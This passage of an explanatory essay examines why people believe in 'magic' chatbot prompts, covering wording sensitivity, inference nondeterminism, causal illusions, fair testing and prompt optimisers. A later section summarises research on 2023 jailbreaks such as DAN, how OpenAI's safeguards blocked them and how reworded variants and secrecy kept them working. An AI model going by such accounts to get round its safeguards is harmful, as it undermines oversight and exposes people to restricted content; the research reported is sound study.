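The two commercial models coped much better with padding, the change most like the layout experiments of 2023, but not much better with word-level errors. These figures overstate the effect of a typical change because they cover only the worst change of each type. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so some of the apparent sensitivity may be chance. GPT-5 might have done better with its normal amount of reasoning, but reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss from the most harmful word-level errors from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

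The largest recent effects involve instructions that are simple to state and hard to follow. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer in an exact number of words, N. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time when told "Answer using exactly N words", but only 33.8% of the time when told to avoid any number of words other than N. A positive sentence with the number at the end scored only 36.7%, so negative wording doesn't fully explain the drop. In a larger group of 11 models, the clumsy "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain version. Another wording, "Use no word count except N", moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

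Unlike a promised tip, these words are the instruction itself, and the weaker wordings lowered compliance on average instead of helping about as often as they hurt. This gives some support to the advice to state a requirement plainly. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, similarly concludes that sensitivity has changed form. Later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but they can still react to the requested output format or the tools available to them.

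### Wording, sampling and servers

A user who rewords a question and gets a different answer cannot tell from that alone whether the new wording caused the change, because sampling can also change the answer. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, two identical requests at temperature 1 would get different answers about half the time. With a gap of 4 between the scores, they would differ less than 4% of the time.

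Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of variation, but the answers can still differ. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

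The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the token it chose.

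Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of it.

Meincke and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, but GPT-4o got many questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. If the polite and commanding requests ran at different times, server conditions could explain part of the large differences between their results.

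*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared sources of variation in answers. When GPT-4o mini received identical requests at temperature zero, the number of different answers was about 24% of the number of runs. Changing the input raised this to 57%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. These figures count any difference in the text, so many of the answers may have meant the same thing.

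The causes are harder to separate in reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that these models are especially sensitive to rounding, because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. Users also often can't turn off sampling in these models. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's service rejects temperature settings for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's accepts but ignores them. When DeepSeek-R1 was given the same question twice with the temperature supposedly at zero, both answers were correct but the working was different.

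Companies also update models without announcing it, so someone who tried one prompt last week and a reworded one today may have been using two different models. For this reason, *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tested competing methods on the same day and used a fixed version of the model where the provider offered one.

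## Why do people come to believe in prompts that do nothing, and how can a claim be tested?

A chatbot's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, and many of them are good. Someone who adds a phrase to every request will therefore often get a good answer, whether or not the phrase does anything. Psychologists studied how animals and people respond to such coincidences long before chatbots existed.

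### Rewards that would have come anyway

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner described the classic experiment in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock brought food within reach at regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a ritual so distinctive that two observers could agree on how often it occurred. One walked in anticlockwise circles between feeds, and another kept pushing its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner reasoned that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived and so did it more often, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time food came. After Skinner stopped the food, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before the habit mostly disappeared.

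Skinner compared the birds to card players who have rituals for changing their luck. A blog post, *Prompt as a magic incantation* (2024), extended the comparison to people who write elaborate prompts. But other psychologists have doubted Skinner's interpretation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) re-examined the experiment, and Timberlake and Lucas (1985) compared Skinner's account with stimulus substitution, a rival that Staddon and Simmelhag had outlined. In stimulus substitution, an animal treats a signal for food much as it would treat the food itself. A hungry pigeon may therefore peck because pigeons peck around food, not because a peck once happened to coincide with a meal. In a later chapter, Staddon wrote that Skinner had persuaded readers partly by inviting them to empathise with the pigeon.

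The pigeons are therefore a weak model for chatbot users, but the dispute suggests a better comparison. Offering a chatbot a tip or threatening it isn't a random accident either, because people already use tips and threats on each other. Skinner noticed something similar in bowlers who keep twisting their arm after releasing the ball. The twist can't steer the ball, but it resembles movements that could have done so a moment earlier.

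There is better evidence about people. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of their group's experiments on why people believe that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. In a typical experiment, participants imagine that they are doctors and look through the records of 40 or 50 fictitious patients. Some of the patients took a drug, and some recovered. The participants then rate how well the drug works, from 0 to 100. The right answer depends on a simple difference:

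Δp = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it)

If 80 out of 100 patients recover with the drug and 80 out of 100 recover without it, the difference in recovery rates (Δp) is zero and there is no reason to credit the drug. Participants often credit it anyway. The illusion is stronger when recovery is common, for instance when 75% of patients recover rather than 25%. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* gives the example of a football fan who always watches from her lucky armchair. If her team usually wins, the armchair will usually seem to work.

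The illusion is also stronger when most patients take the drug, because more of them then happen to recover after taking it. Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided which patients to treat. For one group of participants, the drug always caused side effects in the patients, and for the other it never did. Participants who saw no side effects gave the drug more often and believed in it more strongly, although it was useless in both groups.

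A promised tip meets all these conditions. Good answers are common, the promise is easy to type, and a user who wants the best possible answer has no reason to leave it out. After 100 requests, such a user may have seen 80 good answers with the phrase but never tried a request without it, so they can't calculate the half of the formula that depends on those requests. If people judge prompts as they judge imaginary drugs, useless phrases will look more effective as chatbots answer more questions well.

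A person can come to believe in a phrase without trying it. In another of the experiments, some participants chose which patients to treat while others watched the same sequence of treatments and recoveries. Both groups formed similar illusions. Someone who reads about other people's successful prompts is in much the same position as the watchers.

These experiments explain how a useless phrase can seem to work, but not why people try one in the first place. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski gave an influential answer in *Magic, Science and Religion* (1954), based on his fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Villagers on the inner lagoon caught fish with poison, a safe and reliable method, and used no magic for it. Islanders performed extensive rituals for fishing on the open sea, which was dangerous and where the catch could depend on whether shoals appeared. Trobriand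 gardeners knew a great deal about soils, seasons and pests, and Malinowski wrote that a gardener would smile at the idea of skimping on the work and relying on magic. Gardeners used magic for what they could not control, such as drought.

Prompting is uncertain but not very dangerous. Someone who wants a story from ChatGPT can describe it carefully and still can't control which of many possible stories comes out, and promising a tip gives them something else to try. If Malinowski's account applies, people should use magic prompts mostly for tasks where the results vary, and rarely for tasks like converting miles to kilometres, which seems likely. But fishing on the open sea was both dangerous and uncertain, so the comparison can't show that uncertainty alone is enough to make people turn to magic.

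### How a useless phrase scores seven out of ten

Suppose people try 200 phrases, ten times each, on a task that a model gets right 30% of the time, and none of the phrases has any effect. The table shows roughly how many phrases will get each score.

| Successes out of 10 | Expected number of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 77 |
| 3 | 53 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 or more | 2 |

The chance that any one useless phrase scores 7 or more is about 1.06%. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is much higher:

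1 − (1 − 0.0106)^200 ≈ 0.88

Whoever tried that phrase saw it more than double the usual success rate, and will reasonably want to post it. Nobody posts the 77 phrases that scored 2 or less. The winning phrase will average 3 on ten new attempts, like all the others, and has about a 1% chance of scoring 7 or more again.

This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. If 200 people try one phrase each, the person who gets a lucky score doesn't know about the other 199. If someone had tested only one phrase, chosen in advance, a score of 7 would be fairly good evidence. It is weak evidence when it is the best of 200 scores, and a reader who sees only the post can't tell which case applies.

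People can also be misled by trying a phrase only after a bad answer. Suppose a model answers a certain question well 70% of the time. A user gets a bad answer, adds "This is very important to my career" and asks again in a new conversation. Even if the added sentence does nothing, the second answer will be good 70% of the time, so the sentence will seem to fix seven bad answers out of ten. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad result is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Unusually good answers also tend to be followed by worse ones, but users have no reason to add a phrase after a good answer, so they don't see it appear to make answers worse. A fairer comparison would be to ask the original question again without the added sentence.

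Retrying within the same conversation is harder to interpret because the model also has its failed answer and the user's complaint, which may contain useful information that the first prompt lacked.

### How people test their own prompts

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise trying to design a chatbot by writing prompts. The researchers gave them a tool for systematic testing, but the participants mostly tried ideas as they occurred to them. They tended to overgeneralise from what they saw and expected instructions to work as they would on a person.

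If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a useless phrase added to the prompt will appear to work on the first try 30% of the time. Someone who judges phrases by a single try will therefore adopt many useless ones and discard some good ones. Expecting the model to react like a person also affects which phrases people try, and makes a success easy to explain afterwards.

*Botender* (2025), which presents a tool for communities that want to design their own bots, cites research in which non-experts focused on editing a prompt for one situation and did not test it in others. Someone who checks only the answer they were trying to correct won't notice whether the change made other answers worse.

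Teaching helps somewhat. Tran (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, reports that a 45-minute lesson probably made learners modestly better at telling a model what they wanted it to compute. Learning to test a cause may be easier. Matute and colleagues found that people in the drug experiments noticed the drug did nothing if the researchers told them to find out whether it worked and to give it to about half the patients. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* is more cautious about the benefits of teaching. A chatbot user could run a similar test by tossing a coin before each request and leaving out a favourite phrase if it lands tails.

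### Asking the model why it worked

Some users ask the chatbot whether the tip helped. It usually gives a fluent answer, but the answer is weak evidence because the model has written only one reply and cannot compare it with the one it would have written without the tip. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. A user who asks "Why did the tip help?" also tells the model that it did.

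In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the words that affect their answers. They inserted words into questions, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the model's explanation mentioned the insertion. In their illustration, a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the sentence says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy.

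The researchers used two models with about 8 billion weights each. At first, there was almost no correlation between whether an insertion had changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, so the explanations were about as useful as guessing for finding out which words mattered. Cheah and colleagues then rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion only when it had changed the answer, which raised the correlation to as much as 0.664, where 1 would be perfect. Training can therefore make these explanations more accurate, but a user can't assume that a particular chatbot has been trained to do so.

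A different test gave more encouraging results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions and explain them. For example, a model might have to decide from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation provided:

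gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% of the time with them, the gain would be 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. They rose with model size within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, which is a reason not to dismiss their explanations altogether.

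But 5–15% of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

A model's reports about its own motivation deserve particular suspicion. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), changing the framing changed what models reported about their own state, even though the state stayed the same. When a model writes that a tip made it try harder, it may just be continuing a conversation about tips and effort. Its explanation can still suggest something to test, such as whether it misunderstood a word in the original request.

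### A fair test

The following procedure would test whether promising a $200 tip makes a model more accurate. The order matters because the early steps prevent the tester from changing the claim to fit the results.

1. State the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "Tipping works" is too vague. "Adding this sentence raises the share of school maths problems that this model gets right" specifies the phrase, the task, the model and the measure.
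2. Decide how to score the answers before seeing any of them. Otherwise it is easy to end up counting longer answers as better ones.
3. Write a placebo, a phrase of the same length that promises nothing, and put it in the same place. "I am writing this on a Tuesday" might do. If the placebo raises the score as much as the tip, the money isn't the reason.
4. Let a random number decide which version of the prompt to send next. Someone who sends all the tipped prompts in the morning and all the others in the evening may be measuring how busy the servers were.
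5. Hide from the grader which prompt produced each answer, and delete any remarks that would give it away, such as thanks for the tip.
6. Confirm the result on fresh questions. This is essential if the phrase won a contest among several, because its winning score probably includes some luck.
7. Repeat the test on another model and on a later version of the same one. A phrase that works on only one model may still be useful, but it is a fact about that model and not about AI in general.

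Researchers often skip the placebo. The Wharton tests of tips and threats, for example, compared each phrase only with the plain prompt. But a placebo may not be inert. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for irrelevant trivia that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a maths competition. A few facts about things like honey and dolphins cut it from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses with a placeholder copied from the formatting instructions instead of its answer. Trivia chosen to distract is an extreme case, but it is a good reason to use several placebos and to include the plain prompt as well.

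The test also has to be large enough. Suppose a phrase really does raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, which would be a valuable improvement. If each prompt gets ten attempts, the better one will score lower than the plain one about 24% of the time and tie with it about 17% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed for each prompt:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

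Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the phrase does nothing, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The test therefore needs 356 attempts per prompt, or 712 in all, and adding a placebo prompt brings the total to 1,068. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take 93 attempts per prompt, while detecting a rise to 35% would take 1,377.

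These numbers assume that every attempt uses a different question. Asking one question 356 times with each prompt would show only whether the phrase helps with that question. A tester often needs fewer attempts when testing both prompts on the same questions, since the hard questions are then hard for both. Someone who tests 200 useless phrases at the 5% level should expect about ten false positives, half of which will look like improvements.

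Few people will send 712 requests by hand, but a short program can do it. Someone asking everyday questions may not need to run the test, because an effect too small to notice in a few dozen requests won't make much difference to them. Testing matters more for a company that sends millions of requests, or for anyone who tells the public that a phrase works.

### Alchemy or behavioural science?

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting is a behavioural science, though many AI researchers look down on it as alchemy. If we met intelligent aliens, they argue, playing card games with them could teach us things we would struggle to learn by dissecting them. Prompting similarly studies what a model does, while mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model are doing, is closer to dissection. Holtzman and Tan think researchers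 need both.

One example involves ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. By prompting a model, researchers found that it could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other shifts. They learned something about where the ability came from without looking inside the model. The experiment also differs from a post about tipping because the researchers varied one thing and compared the results.

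Critics object that a researcher can try many prompts and report only the best score. They compare this to p-hacking, where a scientist analyses the same data in different ways until something looks significant. Holtzman and Tan answer that a model can't do anything without a prompt, so it makes no sense to ask how good the model is on its own. A better score from a better prompt shows what the model and prompt can do together, just as a program's speed depends on the computer it runs on. They think the real problem is that researchers don't optimise their prompts enough.

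This is a good answer when the prompt keeps scoring well. It doesn't work for the best of 200 useless phrases, whose score falls from 7 back to 3, because the model could never reliably score 7 with that phrase. Testing more phrases would make the problem worse, since the best of 2,000 useless ones would probably score at least 8 by chance.

Holtzman and Tan also point out that plant breeders improved crops long before anyone understood genetics. The comparison is apt, but breeding has a built-in check. A breeder who saves seed from the tallest plant finds out next season whether the height was inherited or the plant just had good soil. Prompting needs a similar check, and Holtzman and Tan recommend testing discoveries on different models to separate general abilities from quirks of one model. They accept that many people prompt without rigour. Much of the trade in magic phrases can fairly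 be called alchemy, but a controlled experiment isn't alchemy just because its input is ordinary English.

### Letting a program do the searching

Automatic prompt optimisers, which are programs that write and test prompts, can try far more wordings than most enthusiasts, so they should be especially likely to find some that score well by chance. The usual protection is to keep some of the questions out of the search and test the chosen prompt on them.

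GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues' optimiser, starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few practice questions. A language model then reads the questions, the attempted answers, the scores and any other feedback, such as an error message from a computer program. It tries to work out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the practice questions, GEPA runs it on a second set of questions, which it uses only to choose between prompts.

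GEPA picks the next prompt to build on at random from those with the best score on at least one question in the second set, favouring those that lead on more questions. A prompt that is mediocre overall may have succeeded on a question where the others failed, and its instructions may be worth developing. When Agrawal and colleagues made the program always build on the prompt with the highest average, it tended to get stuck after an early success. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second set.

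Like the score of 7 out of 10, that average is probably still too high, because the prompt was chosen for scoring best on those questions. Agrawal and colleagues therefore took their final results from a third set that the optimiser had not seen. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average over six tasks rose from 53.03 to 65.22. Most of GEPA's work went into checking prompts on the second set rather than learning from the practice questions.

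The prompts it found were mostly detailed instructions. In one task, a system had to answer questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was one short sentence that told the model which inputs to turn into a query. GEPA's version was much longer and explained that the first search often covers only part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. If the first search had found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, for example, the model should search for the region. The system's score on this task rose from 38 to 69. A new employee could use the same advice, which is more than can be said for a promised tip. (Optimisers do sometimes produce wording that looks like a charm, as with "Take a deep breath".)

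The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unaltered prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score rose to 62.03, with gains on all six tasks, so the prompts weren't just exploiting quirks of the Qwen model. Some gains were small. On the 2025 AIME maths competition, which has only 30 problems, the rise from 49.33 to 52.67 is equivalent to solving one extra problem.

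Other optimised prompts did worse on the unseen questions than the simple prompts they replaced. An older optimiser called MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's AIME score from 27.33 to 20.00. A version of GEPA that combines parts of successful prompts lowered the same model's score on an instruction-following test from 36.90 to 28.23. Each optimiser had selected its prompt as the best it could find.

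## How do prompt beliefs spread and change?

Few people run a controlled test before they adopt a prompt. They pick it up from a post, a screenshot or a friend, and whether it seems plausible depends partly on how they think chatbots work. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of their data, only 28% knew that a chatbot predicts words from learned patterns, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer. Using a chatbot doesn't teach people how it works, because a predicted answer looks the same as one from a database.

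These mistaken beliefs make some magic prompts seem reasonable. Someone who thinks the answer is in a database might expect the right keywords to retrieve a better one. A third of the respondents thought that programmers had written rules for how AI should write, and someone who believes this could easily suppose that a password turns the rules off. The survey didn't ask about prompts, so these connections are guesses. But *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) found in focus groups that people's folk theories about chatbots affect how they use them. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects.

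### Spells, demons and screenshots

People who spend the most time on unusual prompts also have folk theories. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked them to suggest others. The participants included Microsoft and Google employees, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

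The participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses. Individual participants suggested "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". In some group chats, people called prompts spells and models demons. One man described his opening prompts, which set the scene, as summoning something he would then command.

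Inie and colleagues concluded that the activity required an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together and see what happens without expecting to understand why. One participant compared it to hacking at something with a machete. Another rejected the word "toolbox", because people know what their tools do, and instead described a pile of unidentified powders and potions.

The same man said calling it magic helps you "keep yourself honest" and not believe your own hype about the models. The word reminded him that "you're just messing around with things you don't understand". He used it to avoid claiming knowledge he didn't have, which is almost the opposite of magical thinking.

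The participants learned mainly from each other. One estimated that the most active group on Twitter (now X) consisted of at most a dozen people, who borrowed and varied each other's ideas. Even professionals who tested models for companies looked to Twitter for techniques. Much of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered around the internet. These usually left out failed attempts, and they didn't show how the model would have responded to a plain request. Most participants kept no structured records of their prompts or results, although many thought they should.

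Prompts also stopped working when companies updated their models, sometimes within weeks. General strategies, such as inventing a fictional setting, lasted longer than particular wordings. These updates made failures hard to interpret, because the company may have blocked a prompt that fails today, or the prompt may never have worked reliably. People who believe in a prompt can always assume that the company blocked it, and for jailbreaks they are often right.

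### How jailbreaks travelled in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days.

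The researchers used software to sort jailbreaks with similar texts into 131 families of prompts, which they called "communities". About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared prompts from each of these small families, which disappeared after 42 days. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts on average. The oldest of the large families contained the original DAN prompt and its close variants. It first appeared in the data on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later.

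Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. The delay may have been deliberate, because Discord users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly in case the companies noticed. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on websites.

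Shen and colleagues then tested 55 prompts from the large families and 129 from the small ones, using questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted. The table shows the percentage of questions that three versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
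| March | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100.0 |
| June | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| November | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

Success rates like these depend heavily on the choice of questions. The March version answered 41% of them without a jailbreak, because the set included subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which it rarely refused to discuss. It answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with one. Many of these prompts therefore had a real effect, unlike most promises of a tip. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

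Some jailbreaks worked worse than using no jailbreak. The March version readily wrote campaign emails when asked directly, but it declined when the request included a jailbreak that gave it a sexual persona, because campaign emails were not part of the character's job. Someone who added the jailbreak to every request would never have discovered that the model complied without it.

By November, adding the typical jailbreak from a large family reduced the share of questions the model answered from 42% to 10%. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the blocked prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. But small changes to the wording raised the highest success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, which helps explain why people kept producing variants of the same few texts.

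The variants also tended to get longer. The average jailbreak had 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as an ordinary shared prompt, and the longest ones appeared around the time of OpenAI's updates. Users may have thought that stronger safeguards required more elaborate prompts. In a test of 55 prompts, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). That result could easily be chance, though the test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from longer prompts.

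Popularity also did not reliably predict success. In March, prompts from the large families did only about four percentage points better on average than prompts from the small ones, although 27% of prompts in the large families succeeded over 95% of the time, compared with 12% in the small families. In November, the small families did better, perhaps because OpenAI had seen less of them.

If so, the Discord users had a good reason for secrecy. A jailbreak that works becomes less useful as it spreads, because the company has the motive and opportunity to block it, and does so within months. OpenAI has no need to stop people from offering ChatGPT $200, so a useless phrase like that can circulate for years.

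### What votes can select for

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, tried to sort good jailbreaks from bad ones by popular vote. It let people submit jailbreaks and published them after a brief check. Logged-in users could vote for prompts that worked and against those that didn't, and the site listed prompts by net votes (votes for minus votes against).

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used 188 archived copies of the site to track 76 of its prompts through 2023 as the top-ranked ones changed. They wanted realistic data for testing jailbreak detectors, so they had to guess how people chose prompts from the list. They assumed that a novice picks a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, while an experienced user follows the prompts whose votes are growing fastest.

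Suppose a site lists only two jailbreaks. The old one has 1,000 net votes when an update stops it from working, and it then loses 10 votes a week. The new one works, and it starts from zero and gains 40 a week. After ten weeks, the old prompt has 900 votes and the new one has 400. A novice who chooses in proportion to total votes will pick the broken prompt 69% of the time (900 out of 1,300). An experienced user will pick the new one because only its total is rising. The new prompt takes 20 weeks to catch up with the old one.

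Voting can therefore slowly weed out prompts that obviously fail. Voters can see whether the model refused, and hundreds of voters together have more experience than one person with a screenshot. But each voter tries different questions on whatever version of the model is running that day. The site also ranks popular prompts higher, so more people try them and vote for them. And votes are weak evidence that a prompt produces correct answers, because people who ask forbidden questions often don't know the answers. A prompt that produces made-up answers may get as many votes as one that produces true ones.

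Users' labels were also unreliable. Piet and colleagues sorted a set of prompts from Shen and colleagues' database and found that only about a third were general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user could combine with any forbidden request. Many of the others were long role-play stories meant to produce sexual content. Some were harmful requests with no jailbreak, or were basically harmless.

The jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues trained a program to recognise them using the first month of data and did not retrain it. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, so most later prompts still resembled the early ones. This is partly because most of the data consisted of repeated samples from the 76 JailbreakChat prompts. But it is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that people mostly modified existing texts rather than inventing new ones.

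### Shared prompts as folklore

People modify harmless prompts in the same way. *Don't worry about formalities* (Gunderson, 2025) studied the "eigenprompt", a set of standing instructions for ChatGPT that a user called eigenrobot posted on X in October 2024. Users bookmarked that version 7,700 times and two other versions about 3,300 times each. Many wrote their own variations and compared the results on different models.

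The eigenprompt asks for informal, sarcastic answers that push back against the user. In February 2025, someone posted Claude's advice on dancing to electronic music, and several readers immediately recognised the prompt. One wrote that he "can smell eigenprompt from a mile out". Gunderson argues that people use such prompts to define the relationship they want with a chatbot, in this case one with some friction instead of constant politeness.

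The text also contains folk theories about how models work. The instruction to output a row of exclamation marks if a policy prevents a straight answer assumes that the model can tell when this is happening and will report it. Another instruction, to reply dismissively to irritating requests, assumes that the model can be irritated. For these reasons, Gunderson calls the eigenprompt a piece of "algorithmic folklore", a creative tradition that develops between people and automated systems. It has one or two known versions and many local ones, as a folk song does.

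The eigenprompt can resemble folklore and still be useful. Instructions about tone usually work, and the readers who recognised the eigenprompt's style had good evidence that it worked. But people copy the instruction about exclamation marks along with the rest, whether or not it has any effect. Someone who likes the overall result has little reason to find out which sentences produced it.

A single screenshot can easily show a change of tone or an answer to a forbidden question, but not a small gain in accuracy. Social media is therefore fairly good for finding prompts that change a model's style or get past a refusal, but poor for finding prompts that make it more accurate.

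### Who gains from secret wording?

Some people benefit from the belief that wording is a secret, even if they hold it sincerely, and the simplest benefit is attention. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed said about 100,000 people saw a tweet about getting ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Another said he wanted to be hired for this kind of work.

Goedecke finds some influencers' posts silly, including one about a prompt that would be "a 20k growth consultant in your pocket". The post implies that the right text can get a business expensive advice for free. He argues that the basic weakness of a ready-made prompt is that its author knew nothing about the reader's situation. When he needs help with a software bug, he types an ordinary request and spends his time giving the model the relevant facts.

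Shen and colleagues documented a more organised business. By late 2023, users were combining jailbreaks with language models, offering the packages as a service on websites, and increasingly using forums such as Reddit to promote them. FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site, hosted 405 of the jailbreaks in their collection. People who use a packaged jailbreak don't need to understand the prompt, and they have no easy way to check whether the model would have answered without it.

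Anyone who sells prompts or courses on prompting has a similar incentive. Advice to say exactly what you want and include the relevant facts takes a minute to give, so it is hard to charge much for it. A collection of 500 secret prompts looks more valuable, and each new model is a reason to sell an updated edition. Some of these products may still be useful, such as a course that teaches people to test their prompts. But buyers should ask how the results compare with those from a plain request.

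The one benefit Goedecke sees in the hype is that it gives people ideas. Someone who has never thought of asking a chatbot about marketing strategy may try it after seeing an advertisement for a magic marketing prompt, and that is useful even if the special wording adds nothing.

### Is magic a harmful metaphor?

The language of spells could encourage this trade by making prompts seem mysterious. Willison, whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, promoted the comparison in 2022 but then had second thoughts. In *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?*, Willison (2022) explained that it was meant to tell other programmers what to expect. No manual lists exactly what each phrase will do, so people have to experiment, collect fragments that seem to work and combine them. His example was "Trending on artstation", a phrase that improved pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion,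 though people could only partly guess why. He also thought the many stories about wizards who lose control of their spells were a useful warning.

The objection was that the public might take the metaphor more literally. People who hear that AI is magic may conclude that they can never understand it, or expect it to solve problems that it can't. Willison accepted this and decided to keep using the metaphor with programmers, who knew that the models ran on mathematics, and to look for better explanations for everyone else.

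This seems right, and the interviews support it. The man who called prompting magic to keep himself honest already knew a lot about language models, so the word reminded him of what he didn't know. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers in a database would instead take the word as an explanation, and it would be another wrong one.

In *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, the anthropologists Malefyt and Artz (2026) argue that good prompting works like a magical ritual because both require precise words, a suitable setting and the right sequence of steps. They don't claim that anything supernatural happens, or that the user has to believe in the ritual. Following the anthropologist Stanley Tambiah, they hold that a magical rite should be judged by whether it brings about the desired result, not by whether it is true.

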